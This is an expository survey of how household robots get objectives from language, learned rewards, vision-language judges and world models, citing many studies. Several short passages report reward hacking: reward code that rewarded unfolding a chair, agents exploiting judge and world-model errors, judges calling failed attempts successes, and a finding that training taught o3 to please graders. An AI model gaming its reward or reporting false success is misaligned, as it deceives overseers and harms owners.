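If someone asks for a tidy kitchen in one sentence, a human housekeeper knows roughly what to do. Researchers have tried for years to let agents work from such instructions too. An agent can take the instruction as an input to its policy or infer a reward from it. A language model can turn the instruction into reward code. A vision-language model, which handles images and text together, can use images of the robot to score how well it followed the instruction.

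### Commands before large language models

By 2018, agents could follow simple typed commands, but only if a programmer had written a reward that covered every command. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, pointed out that writing such a reward requires "a full interpreter of the instruction language". If the command is to build an L shape from red blocks, the reward program has to accept an L in any position and orientation, wherever the blue blocks are, and reject every other arrangement. Bahdanau and colleagues thought that writing an interpreter for everyday language, which is ambiguous, would mean solving fundamental problems of language understanding.

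Bahdanau and colleagues instead trained a reward model on pictures of finished work. The model takes an instruction and a picture of the blocks, and estimates the probability that the picture shows the instruction carried out. The agent receives a reward of 1 when this probability is above one half, and 0 otherwise. The model learns from correct arrangements as examples of success and from whatever the agent produces as examples of failure. As the agent improves, more of those supposed failures are really successes, so the researchers discarded the 75% of them that the model rated highest and used only the rest.

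This agent succeeded 99.5% of the time on 990 commands about placing blocks next to one another, while the best agent with a programmed reward reached 99.9%. A harder test used 36 commands to build shapes, for which nobody programmed a reward. People checked 200 of the results and judged 58% correct. The agent succeeded 92% of the time when only the four blocks it needed were present, but 24% when four blocks of another colour were in the way.

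The reward model learned these shapes from 100,000 correct arrangements generated by a program the researchers had written. They therefore still defined each shape in code, although they suggest that people could label pictures instead.

The reward model also held up better than the policy when the environment changed. Making red squares immovable changed how to carry out commands about them but not what the commands meant. The policy's success rate on these commands fell from 98% to 52%, and further training with the unchanged reward model raised it to 69%.

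In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) argued for turning commands into rewards instead of actions, because rewards carry over more easily to new places. For "go to the fruit bowl", a fruit bowl detector could serve as the reward in any house, while the route is different in every house. They tested this in simulated homes, with commands to go somewhere or to move an object from one place to another. In new homes, an agent that had learned to copy the best actions succeeded 8.5% of the time. Planning with a reward learned from demonstrations raised this to 36.4%, and planning with a model fitted directly to the true rewards raised it to 65.7%.

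Both planning figures are for an agent that knows exactly how the new house works. When the agent had to learn this by trial and error, its success with the reward learned from demonstrations fell to 8.0%. The model fitted to the true rewards did hardly better, at 9.2%, because an agent moving at random almost never reached the goal. Potential-based hints raised these success rates to 14.9% and 57.5% respectively, so noise in the learned reward was also a problem. With the learned reward, the agent often got credit for carrying an object to the right place without putting it down.

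Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, noted that most work combining reinforcement learning with language still used artificial sentences built from templates. They hoped that models trained on large collections of text would supply general knowledge, such as what a key is for. They also wrote that using instructions more widely would require an automatic way to tell whether the agent had followed them. Language models have since supplied the general knowledge, but it is still difficult to check whether an agent has followed an instruction.

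### Instructions as an input to the policy

The most direct way to use language is to feed the instruction and the camera images into one network that outputs the robot's next movement. Engineers usually train these vision-language-action models on recordings of people doing tasks, each labelled with an instruction, so nobody has to write a reward. How the robot responds to "tidy" then depends on what the people in the recordings did when asked to tidy.

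A policy of this kind can do well without using the instruction. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that write programs for robots, describes a test in which one policy's results on a set of object-handling tasks were largely unchanged when the instructions were blank. Presumably the scene alone was enough to identify the task. In a real kitchen, people can make many different requests in the same scene, and a robot that ignores the instruction will do whichever chore was most common in its training data.

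Other systems give the sentence to a general-purpose language model, which writes and runs programs that move the robot. Li and colleagues report that AMP1, a system of this kind running Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 104 of 108 trials on twelve real tasks, compared with 30 for the policy π0.5. Only AMP1 had automatic recovery from robot errors, but it succeeded in 94 trials without it. AMP1 needs no reward function to take on a new task, though the experimenters needed some test of success to score the trials.

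### What the owner's wording reveals

An instruction covers only the present request but also contains clues about what the owner will want next time. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer who asks for "the JetBlue flight". If that flight is also the most expensive on offer, the customer might like JetBlue or might like expensive flights. They probably care more about the airline, because they said "JetBlue" instead of "expensive".

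Lin and colleagues assume that people choose their words partly to get the right thing now and partly to describe what they like:

P(sentence | preferences) = α × P(sentence, to get the right thing now) + (1 − α) × P(sentence, to describe the preferences)

Here α is the weight on the present request. Suppose the owner asks for tea in "the blue mug", which is also the largest mug. The robot considers two explanations, that the owner likes blue mugs or that they like large ones, and initially finds them equally likely. "The blue mug" and "the large mug" identify the same mug, so a speaker who cares only about this cup of tea says "blue" half the time under either explanation. A speaker describing their tastes might say "blue" 90% of the time if they like blue and 10% if they like large mugs. With α = 0.5:

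| Explanation | Chance of saying "the blue mug" | Robot's belief afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The owner likes blue mugs | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7 | 70% |
| The owner likes large mugs | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 30% |

Inverse reinforcement learning, which looks only at which mug the owner chose, would have stayed at 50% for each.

Lin and colleagues recruited pairs of people online for a game about booking flights. One player received secret weights on eight features, such as price and airline, and described the flight they wanted. The researchers inferred the weights from the descriptions and checked how often the inferred weights identified the best of three new flights. Weights inferred only from the flights that the descriptions referred to identified the best flight 52.8% of the time. Using only the wording gave 57.8%, and using both gave 59.1%. Guessing would give about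 33%, and knowing three of the eight weights exactly would give 60.2%.

Most of the improvement therefore came from the wording, though its advantage shrank as a game went on, because players kept mentioning the one or two features they felt most strongly about, while each new choice of flight revealed something about all eight. Even when some players tried to describe everything they wanted, the trade-offs between features were still unclear. The weights remain hard to set because a sentence conveys what matters to a person much better than how much it matters.

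### Reward functions written by language models

Eureka, a 2023 system that Li and colleagues describe, established the usual procedure for getting reward code from a language model. The model writes 16 candidate reward functions, and a simulator trains a policy with each one. The system then gives the model statistics on how each part of the reward behaved during training, and the model writes a better batch. For instance, if the points for moving towards a plate stopped rising early in training, the model might lower their weight.

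Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of the tasks in 29 simulated environments and improved a normalised score by 52% on average. Removing the statistics lowered the score by 28.6% on one group of tasks. Text2Reward, a similar system, matched or beat expert rewards on 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks.

The procedure automates the experts' trial and error, so it also needs a way to tell which attempt was best. BIRD, a study by Li and colleagues, reran six such methods and tested 30 design choices. Only four clearly helped, including selecting rewards by how often the trained policy succeeded at the task. But there is no automatic way to count successes at tidying a kitchen. The search is also slow, because BIRD's standard version trains 40 policies.

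A good score doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. BIRD examined 67 policies for a simulated humanoid that had to walk or crawl. Nine earned more than 75% of a reference reward, but two human raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural. Human ratings of how well a policy did its task correlated strongly with the benchmark's scores for simple arm tasks (0.78), but weakly for humanoid tasks (0.26). Another system generated a reward for folding a chair that instead encouraged the robot to unfold it. Reward code has an advantage over a neural network because people can read it before training starts, but they may not see such faults until the robot moves.

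### Rewards that depend on the previous chore

People often give instructions about what order to do chores in, or how to do just one of them. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* that the usual kind of reward can't express some of these instructions, no matter who writes the reward.

A simulated robot carries apples and eggs from a table to a sink, and the person wants it to alternate between the two. Suppose one apple and one egg are already in the sink. The robot should now fetch an apple if the egg went in last, or an egg if the apple did. The state lists where every object is but not which arrived last, so it is identical in both cases. A flat reward, which depends only on the state and the action, must therefore give fetching an apple the same score in both.

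Qian and colleagues split the reward into a high-level reward, which scores the choice of the next subtask, and a low-level reward, which scores each movement. The high-level reward depends on the state, the previous subtask and the new one. The low-level reward depends on the state, the current subtask and the action, so it can penalize the robot for going near a stool on the way to fetch an egg but not on the way to fetch an apple.

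They had the language model GPT-4o write 24 rewards of each kind for three simulated tasks, then trained policies on the usable ones. The table shows how many of the policies that completed the task also followed the person's instructions as well as possible:

| Task | Order of subtasks | How to do them | Flat rewards | Two-level rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivering rescue supplies | Finish one type before starting another | Avoid hazards while carrying supplies | 12.5% | 69% |
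| Moving apples and eggs | Alternate between them | Avoid the stool when handling an egg | 0% | 62.5% |
| Making a salad | Chop the vegetables in a set order | None | 10% | 93% |

Thirty people also watched videos of the rescue and salad tasks and rated from 1 to 5 how well the robots followed the instructions. The salad robots with two-level rewards averaged 4.47 for chopping in the right order, compared with 1.70 for those with flat rewards.

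The salad result is the most informative because it shows that good subtasks made the reward easier to write even when they weren't strictly necessary. Chopped vegetables remain visible, so a flat reward could have expressed the order, but only one of the flat rewards did. For a flat reward, the language model had to work out from coordinates whether the robot was chopping an onion, whereas the two-level version had a subtask called chopping an onion.

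The apples and eggs present the same problem as the two cups and two cupboards, and adding the last delivery to the state would also solve it. The two-level method also had help from its designers, who supplied the list of subtasks and separated the instructions about order from those about movement, while the flat version received them combined. An owner who says "tidy the kitchen" supplies neither the subtasks nor the order.

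### Judging the work from video

A model that understands pictures might be able to judge whether a kitchen is tidy, even if nobody can write a test for tidiness. MineCLIP, an early example from 2022, learned from online videos of people narrating their Minecraft play. It scored how well a short clip matched a sentence, and an agent could use the score as its reward. According to *Yuheng* (2026), similarity scores of this general kind work in narrow settings but degrade when the viewpoint, lighting or robot changes.

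Newer judges are built on large vision-language models. One prompt in *SOLE-R1* (2026) gives a model the previous and current camera images and instructs it to estimate what percentage of the task is complete, without overestimating when unsure. *TOPReward* (2026) uses the model's internal probabilities, given the video so far, to measure the evidence that the robot has finished, because many models are better at understanding a video than at expressing progress as a number.

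In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models to score videos of whole robot attempts from 1 to 5. Most robot recordings show successes, so they turned some into failures by cutting the video off before the end or pairing it with a mismatched instruction. For example, they paired a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with an instruction to clean the pot. When trained without these artificial failures, the smaller of their two models had an average error of 1.45 points instead of 0.85.

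They then used the larger model as the reward for a real robot arm learning two tasks it had not trained on, and tested each resulting policy 20 times:

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

This is good evidence that a robot can learn a short task from a sentence and an automatic judge. A person was still the better judge on both tasks, although the 10-point gap on the drawer task is a difference of only two attempts out of 20.

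*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. It scored them on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures identified correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Judges did well when they only had to see which object had moved, but none scored above 0.60 when success depended on physical contact, as in assembling small parts.

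Thirty of the attempts were failed household chores in a kitchen. Gemini 3 Flash labeled 60% of them successful, and 43% when the researchers ran it again. RoboReward's larger model labeled all 30 successful. In one video, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, which stays empty, but another judge, Gemma 4, described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. When Gemma 4's written reasoning expressed doubt, its final answer was often still "success". The 13 judges didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, such as Gemini 4 Argon, which may do better.

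Suppose a robot succeeds in 10 of its first 100 attempts, and its judge accepts 90% of successes and 60% of failures. The judge rewards 9 successes and 54 failures, so six of every seven rewards go to failures. If the judge's mistakes are random, the robot can still learn slowly, because a success is more likely to earn a reward than a failure. But if the judge always accepts a towel covering the sink, the robot will learn to cover the sink.

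Mistaken rewards aren't always harmful. Early in training, Bahdanau and colleagues' reward model wrongly accepted many situations, which they suspect helped the agent by giving it easier goals. But their model kept learning from the agent's new attempts and became stricter, which a fixed reward model would not do.

One reason models overestimate a robot's progress may be how engineers train them. *Yuheng* describes the common practice of labelling each moment of a successful demonstration by how much of the video has passed, so that the halfway point counts as 50% progress. A model trained this way can learn that progress increases with time, and then give rising scores to a robot that is stuck.

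Training the robot can also make the judge less reliable. In the tray task of *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026), training reduced the number of failed attempts that the judge accepted, but the judge accepted a larger share of the failures that remained. Most of these happened below the tray's rim, where the camera had a poor view.

Specialised training helps most on familiar robots. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a judge with a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on new recordings of the same model of robot. On recordings from other laboratories and robots, it ranked a random success above a random failure 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the model it was built from.

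### What people leave unsaid

Stating a task in language is convenient, and it also lets an agent use what a pretrained language model has learned about what people want. Such a model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including recipes, cleaning tips and complaints about housemates. It can therefore predict that someone who wants a tidy kitchen also wants the vase unbroken and doesn't want letters thrown out with the milk carton. A written reward that omits the vase leaves it unprotected, but when a request omits the vase, the model can still apply what it knows about vases, much as shared norms fill the gaps in a contract.

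In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) from Stanford and Caltech connected the vision-language model GPT Astra to a humanoid robot and told it to explore a kitchen it had never seen. The model chose where to look, saved images, and used the data to build a simulated copy of the room. For each request, it then chose which ready-made skills to use, such as walking to a place, picking something up or opening a drawer. Each skill reported whether it had worked, so the model could revise its plan. The team did not train the system for this kitchen or these tasks.

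In one demonstration, the robot gathered the coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away the milk and juice cartons that had gone bad. In another, a person said they had forgotten their medicine and asked the robot to get it. The robot remembered which drawer the medicine was in, took it out and handed it over, although nobody had mentioned a drawer or written a reward for handing things to people.

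These demonstrations show that the robot can do the tasks, but not how often it succeeds. The cleaning request was also quite specific about which objects to move and where to put them. The words "tidy up the kitchen" appear on the team's website in an illustrative run in the simulated copy, and that prompt goes on to mention the coffee bags and the cartons. HomeBody is stronger evidence that a model can work out how to carry out a request than that it can decide what a tidy kitchen looks like.

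A language model may also have relevant knowledge that it doesn't use. Li and colleagues describe a test with a four-legged robot. A reward that Eureka wrote without safety instructions worked in simulation, but the real robot did not move forward. A later version, DrEureka, prompted the model to consider safety when writing the reward, and the resulting robot walked at 1.21 metres per second. The model presumably already had the knowledge that a robot shouldn't strain its motors, but it had to be prompted to take that into account.

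### Does language remove the need for rewards?

HomeBody and AMP1 are good evidence that stating a task in language can spare people from specifying a reward, at least for the owner. Neither system needs a new reward function for a new chore, and their language models already encode far more about kitchens than any engineer could write down. If such systems keep improving, writing a reward for each household task may come to seem unnecessary.

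One objection is that a sentence leaves things out just as a reward does. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed robot attempts on a benchmark. In about a quarter of them, the success test included a condition the instruction never mentioned or contradicted the instruction. A robot told to put a pot on the stove might fail because the pot had to face a certain way. A capable model can often fill such gaps correctly, as a human listener would, but it has to guess what the owner wants, and no error message appears when it guesses wrong.

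The model's guesses are also based on people in general. Most people pour sour milk away, so a well-informed model will predict that this owner does too, even if they were saving it for pancakes. In Lin and colleagues' flight game, the researchers drew the preferences at random, so general knowledge about travellers would not have helped, and choosing flights by the inferred weights still gave the wrong one about 41% of the time. Real owners are more predictable. They also make many requests, so a robot that remembers that its owner uses sour milk for pancakes will do better next time. The first request remains difficult, particularly when the robot can't undo a mistake such as throwing the milk away.

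The most fundamental objection is that the language model was also trained with rewards. After a model has learned from text, companies usually train it further on people's judgments of its answers and on tasks that a computer can check. Those rewards influence how the model interprets "tidy the kitchen", so the company now has to solve part of the specification problem that the household had. If such training teaches models to please their graders, as Højmark and colleagues found in o3, the robot may fill gaps in a request with whatever looks good.

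Moving the work of specifying a reward from the owner to the company is still worthwhile, because the company can spend months testing one reward for being a helpful and careful assistant, whereas the owner has a few minutes before leaving the house. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training assistants on the norms of their role, which fits this arrangement well. However, a mistake in the company's reward affects every household using the assistant at once.

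A robot that improves with practice also needs to know which attempts went well, and the request alone doesn't provide that information. Currently, either a person or an automated judge has to compare the state of the kitchen with the request, and automated judges overlook mistakes such as dropped apples.

### Asking the owner

When a request is unclear, the robot can ask what it means. Fu and colleagues' agents could not ask, even when a command mentioned "the bed" in a house with two beds. After the first round of the flight game, the player booking the flights could either guess or ask for another description. Both players lost points for a wrong guess, and a correct guess earned more if the player hadn't asked.

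The players produced 2,568 descriptions in 813 games of six rounds. The first round always included one, so about 43% of the later rounds included another, either because the player booking the flights asked for it or because they had guessed wrong. The players were people who had only eight features to learn about and a clear incentive to ask few questions.

A robot has to make the same trade-off. Suppose it loses 10 points for throwing away milk the owner wanted and 1 point for interrupting them. It should ask whenever it estimates the chance of a mistake is above 10%. If the penalty for interrupting is 5 points, it should ask only when that chance is above 50%. Someone still has to choose these weights, but the problem is milder because an owner can easily say "stop asking me about milk", and an unnecessary question does less damage than a badly chosen penalty for breakages.

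The robot also has to recognise when it is unsure and ask. Gemma 4 did not act on its uncertainty about one of the robot videos, in which a robot left a toy at the mouth of a drawer. Its reasoning raised the question of whether the toy was in the drawer or just at it, but it reported success without answering. A household robot that reasoned this way would note that the owner might want the milk and pour it away anyway.

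The robot can ask only if its owner is available, and this owner is out for an hour and may not look at their phone. The robot can still put the carton back in the fridge and ask later. Waiting does very little harm with milk, but it wouldn't work for a pan that is starting to burn.

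## Learning a model of the world

Before a robot tips a milk carton over the sink, it needs to know where the milk will go and whether the owner wants it there. Learned rewards and instructions in ordinary language mainly address what the owner wants. Other researchers focus on teaching agents to predict the results of their actions, hoping that an agent that can predict what happens in a kitchen will need far less instruction.

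A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next, including after possible actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes a common kind as a probability:

p(next observation | history, action)

A world model usually does not depend on the task, unlike a reward function or a policy. For example, tipping an open milk carton empties it whether the agent was asked to tidy the kitchen or make pancakes.

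Zhu still formally defines a general-purpose agent's goal as maximizing expected total reward, averaged over many environments and tasks. In a footnote, Zhu assumes that the reward function for each task is given, and adds that designing one is an important engineering problem in practice.

### Learning when no reward arrives

A world model learns by comparing its predictions with what a camera then records. Suppose a robot is about to open a cupboard, and its model gives an 80% chance of plates inside and a 20% chance of cups. If the cupboard holds cups, training raises the probability of cups for similar cupboards, and nobody has to decide whether finding cups is good or bad.

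Predicting camera images gives the robot much more to learn from than a sparse reward does. An hour of tidying produces only one informative reward, at the end. In the same hour, a camera that takes one 640 by 360 picture a minute produces almost 14 million pixels, and the robot can compare its model's prediction with each one. Many of those pixels show an unchanging wall, so the pixel count overstates how much the robot learns. But the robot can also learn from events that may not affect the reward, such as a dropped glass, which changes thousands of pixels.

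The model can also learn from videos of other people's kitchens. Video alone shows what tends to happen but not which movements of the robot's arm would cause it, so the model also needs some recordings that include actions, though perhaps not many. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a model called Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft. When they supplied the players' mouse and keyboard actions for only 100 of those hours, the model still got 85% of the benefit of having all the actions, as judged by one measure of image accuracy, and the full benefit as judged by another.

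### Planning with predictions

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes how an agent can plan with such a model. Suppose the robot has to clear a counter with a vase on it. It first estimates the current state from its camera. It proposes several sequences of actions, predicts and scores the result of each, and searches for a sequence that scores better. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, looks again and replans. Control engineers have used this procedure, called model-predictive control, for decades, though usually with equations they wrote themselves instead of a learned model.

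In the table, a clear counter is worth 10 points and each minute costs 0.1. The last column also subtracts 50 points for a broken vase:

| Plan | Predicted time | Predicted chance of breaking the vase | Score without the vase | Score with the vase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sweep everything off with one arm | 1 minute | 90% | 9.9 | −35.1 |
| Move things one at a time | 6 minutes | 1% | 9.4 | 8.9 |
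| Leave the counter alone | 0 minutes | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The robot makes the same predictions with both scores. With the first score, it correctly predicts that the vase will probably break, and sweeps it to the floor anyway. As with the vase in front of the purple door, a more accurate model would not change the robot's choice.

Planning before every movement is slow. An agent can instead practise inside its world model by trying actions in predicted situations and adjusting its policy to score higher. Researchers often call this learning in imagination, and it needs a score just as planning does.

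### The argument for needing fewer rewards

World models could ease the shortage of rewards if many chores require mostly the same knowledge, agents can learn that knowledge through prediction without task rewards, and little is then left to specify for each task.

The first premise is plausible, since plates fall and drawers slide whatever task the robot is doing. LeCun argues that a single model, adjusted for each task, would let knowledge pass from one task to another. An experiment in Minecraft provides some evidence for this. Hafner and colleagues trained a model with actions only from the game's ordinary landscape. It saw two other regions, with different blocks and scenery, only in videos without actions. The model still predicted the effects of actions in those regions about 76% to 80% as well, depending on the measure, as a model that had seen actions everywhere.

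The second premise has better support, including evidence from real robots. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, with no task rewards in either stage. The model could then plan movements for robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data.

The third premise is the weak one. The task-specific part is small if we measure it by the amount of training it takes. LeCun writes that most of the system learns by predicting observations, leaving reward a relatively minor role. But an engineer can still leave out a small part, as happened with the missing term for the vase. Telling the robot which cupboard the cups belong in adds little to what it knows about cups, but a list of everything the owner would be sorry to lose may be long, and the robot can't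 work out which items belong on it from knowing how each one breaks.

A world model can still make the remaining part easier to specify. If the owner starts worrying about the electricity bill, and the model already predicts which appliances will run and for how long, the engineer needs to add only the price of electricity. The engineer can also try out a new reward inside the model and discover the sweeping arm before it breaks a real vase. This makes trial and error safer, but someone still has to notice what is wrong in the results.

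Few of these researchers give difficult rewards as their main motive. Hafner and colleagues come closest. They list "providing rewards in real time", along with safety and resetting the scene, among the obstacles to letting half-trained robots practise in the physical world. Zhu mentions in a footnote that much of the available data may contain no rewards. LeCun objects that a reward is a single number and carries little information, so an agent needs a great many expensive and dangerous trials. Assran and colleagues want to get around the shortage of robot data. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, want robots to cope with movements missing from their training, such as untying a shoelace. Apart from Zhu's footnote, these motives concern how often rewards arrive and how much an agent can learn from them, rather than the difficulty of knowing what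 the reward should be.

### Dynalang and its household hints

People in a kitchen say many things that are not instructions. If someone mentions that they have put the bowls away, a robot cleaning up should move on to the next job, while a robot serving dinner should fetch the bowls from the cupboard. Lin, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Model the World With Language*, argue that it is hard to learn to map such remarks directly to actions, because the right action depends on the task. But the remark helps predict what is in the cupboard whatever the task. They built an agent called Dynalang that learns to use language to make such predictions.

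At each step, Dynalang receives one image and one word or piece of a word. An encoder compresses both into a short internal code. A second network takes this code, a running memory and the agent's latest action, and predicts the next code. A decoder turns each code back into an image, a piece of text, a reward and a prediction of whether the episode will continue. Training reduces the errors in all of these. If the agent reads that the bottle is in the living room and later sees it there, the model learns to connect the sentence with the sight, even without a reward.

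Dynalang then trains its policy on imagined sequences of 15 steps, in which the world model predicts the codes and rewards. The policy learns to choose actions that lead to high predicted rewards.

To test the agent, the researchers built HomeGrid, a simulated house with a kitchen, living room and dining room. The agent sees only the nine squares around it. There are 38 tasks of five types: finding things, picking them up, putting them in bins, moving them to another room and opening bins. Objects sometimes move by themselves. Each bin opens with only one of three actions, chosen again each episode, and a wrong one disables the bin temporarily or permanently. Each time the agent completes a task, it receives a reward of 1 and a new task. The episode ends after 100 steps.

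The agent also receives hints, which a program writes from templates:

| Kind of hint | Example | How the agent could manage without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future observations | The plates are in the kitchen | Search the rooms |
| Dynamics | Use the pedal to open the recycling bin | Try each action and risk disabling the bin |
| Corrections | No, turn around | Keep exploring |

Lin and colleagues compared Dynalang with IMPALA and R2D2, two reinforcement learning methods that have no world model and learn to map images and text directly to actions. All three received the same text. After 50 million steps, Dynalang scored higher with each kind of hint than with the task instructions alone. IMPALA struggled to learn the tasks at all. R2D2 learned to use instructions and corrections, which are closely tied to reward, but its performance fell as the language became more varied. Dynalang also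 did better than both when the only text was the task instructions.

The HomeGrid results come from only two training runs per method, and the methods differ in more than how they handle language. Another experiment, in a game where the agent has to read a manual, better separates the effect of language handling from the other differences. The researchers tested a version that kept a world model for images but passed the text straight to the policy. It did much worse than Dynalang, which suggests that Dynalang's advantage came from predicting text and images together.

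This shows that language can help an agent learn and act, but not how to do without a reward, because HomeGrid's program supplied one throughout. When the instruction was to get the bottle, the program gave a reward of 1 if the agent was holding it. Dynalang learned that the words "get the bottle" predict a reward for picking up the bottle because the program had rewarded that many times. If a programming error had rewarded the agent for standing next to the bottle, Dynalang would have learned to predict and collect that reward.

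### Where newer systems get their objectives

Dynalang builds on an earlier agent in the Dreamer series. Dreamer agents learn by practising inside their own world models. Dreamer 4 went further by learning to find diamonds in Minecraft from recordings, without playing the game during training. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond.

Hafner and colleagues based the agent's rewards on events logged in the game recordings, such as a player obtaining an item. They used these events to define 20 tasks, each with a sparse reward. They trained part of the network to predict these rewards, then trained the policy in imagined play. In 1,000 hour-long games, the agent made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. A policy built on a vision-language model and trained only to imitate the players made the iron pickaxe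 11% of the time.

Dreamer 4's method works for diamonds because Minecraft records when a player picks one up. It doesn't record whether a waterfall is beautiful, so for the waterfall task in the BASALT competition, somebody would first have to label the gameplay recordings. Dreamer 4 would then need the kind of reward model trained on human choices.

V-JEPA 2 instead uses a goal image. The robot is given a picture of the desired result and searches for actions whose predicted result is as close as possible to it. For longer tasks, such as picking up an object and putting it somewhere else, the researchers also supplied pictures of intermediate stages. The arm reached the target position in every attempt at both laboratories. On average across the two, it grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%, and moved a cup to a new place in 80% and a box in 65%.

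A goal image can capture things that nobody thought to mention in a written reward. If the owner photographs the kitchen after tidying it on Sunday, the vase is in the picture, so the robot has a reason to keep it there. But Sunday's newspaper is also in the picture, so the robot has a reason to keep that too. The robot needs a measure of distance between pictures, and that measure gives some differences more weight than others. Suppose it counts changed pixels, and the vase fills 2% of the picture while a new pile of letters fills 5%. A robot that can remove the letters only by breaking the vase will then break it. V-JEPA 2 compares learned representations instead of pixels, so its weights come from training on video, and nobody chose them to match what an owner cares about.

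DreamZero, a system developed by Ye and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA, takes an instruction for a robot and predicts a short video of the robot doing the task, together with the movements that would produce it. It started as a model that generates video. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) calls such systems world-action models and contrasts them with vision-language-action models. In experiments on real robots, DreamZero made more than twice as much progress as the best of those models on new tasks and in new environments. Adding 10 to 20 minutes of video of people or another robot, with no record of their actions, improved its performance on unseen tasks by a further 42% in relative terms.

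DreamZero needs no separate score, but it achieves this by mixing prediction with purpose. Zhu shows that the probability of the next observation and action together can be split like this:

p(observation, action | history, task) = p(observation | history, task) × p(action | history, observation, task)

The first factor on the right is a prediction of what will happen next, given that the robot is doing this task. For "tidy the kitchen", it therefore reflects the kind of tidying in the recordings, as would any policy learned from labelled demonstrations.

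When an agent practises inside a learned world model without recorded rewards, Zhu suggests using a learned reward predictor or a vision-language model to judge its attempts. The judge then has to assess predicted videos, and such judges already make mistakes on real ones, rating attempts as successful when the robot has dropped an apple.

### LeCun's two kinds of cost

LeCun's 2022 proposal gives the objective its own place in the design. His agent minimises a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed, and the cost has a fixed part and a trainable part:

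C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …

The IC terms are intrinsic costs, which designers build in and the agent cannot change. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives damage to the agent and breaking built-in rules of behaviour as examples. LeCun also suggests making the agent find people's pain unpleasant. The TC terms form the critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs, so a robot that once overheated its gripper can learn to expect overheating near the hob. The weights u and v come from the configurator, a module that sets up the agent for each task.

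This agent can calculate how a change in its plan would change the cost, which should make planning much more efficient than for an agent that must discover its rewards by trial and error. But the designers have to write the intrinsic costs, and LeCun says the design of these costs determines the nature of the agent's behaviour. Combining the costs in a weighted sum also raises again the question of how much risk to a vase is acceptable for a clean counter.

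The critic could fill some of the gaps. According to *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), changes in the critic represent the influence of culture, norms and other people. Suppose the designers forgot vases but included a cost for human distress. After the robot breaks a vase and upsets its owner, the critic could learn to expect distress when vases break and steer the robot away from breaking more, but it could equally learn to expect distress only when the owner finds the pieces.

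LeCun wants the intrinsic costs to be immutable so that the agent cannot drift towards bad behaviour. This seems sensible for a cost on hurting people, but it also preserves the designers' mistakes. A separate module, the configurator, has to turn a request such as "tidy the kitchen" into weights and intermediate goals. LeCun calls it the most mysterious part of the proposal and leaves open how it would choose those goals.

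### Plans that work only in the model

An agent that searches for the best predicted result will also tend to find the model's mistakes. Suppose moving things one at a time is the best real plan, but for 1% of all plans the model wrongly predicts an even better result. It might predict, for instance, that a stack of plates will stay upright on the edge of the sink. If the errors are independent, the chance that the robot meets at least one such plan grows with the number it considers:

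| Plans considered | Chance of including a wrongly predicted winner |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% |

More planning can therefore make the result worse. Agents exploit errors in reward models in the same way.

Hafner and colleagues observed that when a player placed a few blocks in an older Minecraft model called Oasis, the model filled in large structures that the player had never built. An agent practising in that model could wrongly learn that placing a few blocks is enough to produce a whole wall.

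Dreamer 4 has several protections against the agent exploiting errors in its world model. The researchers trained the model's predictions on ordinary play instead of recordings selected for success, to avoid what they call "optimistic generations". The part of the network that predicts the future does not receive the task as an input, so it cannot predict diamonds just because the agent is looking for them. The training also penalises the policy for moving too far from what human players do. These protections seem to have been sufficient in Minecraft, because practice in imagination improved the agent's results in the real game. The researchers did not measure how often the agent exploited errors.

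Earlier Dreamer agents could also return to the real environment for new data to "patch holes" in the world model, according to an interview on the podcast TalkRL. A household robot can do the same. If the plates fall unexpectedly, the next camera image differs from the prediction, and the robot can improve both its plan and its model. But this kind of data doesn't correct a wrong score. The robot that swept the vase off the counter correctly predicted that the vase would break, so its experience confirmed the model and gave it no reason to change the score.

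### Details the model drops

A good world model leaves out a lot. Assran and colleagues designed V-JEPA 2 to ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. This saves computation, but the handwriting on an envelope is also hard to predict, and a robot may need it to recognize a letter from its owner's grandmother.

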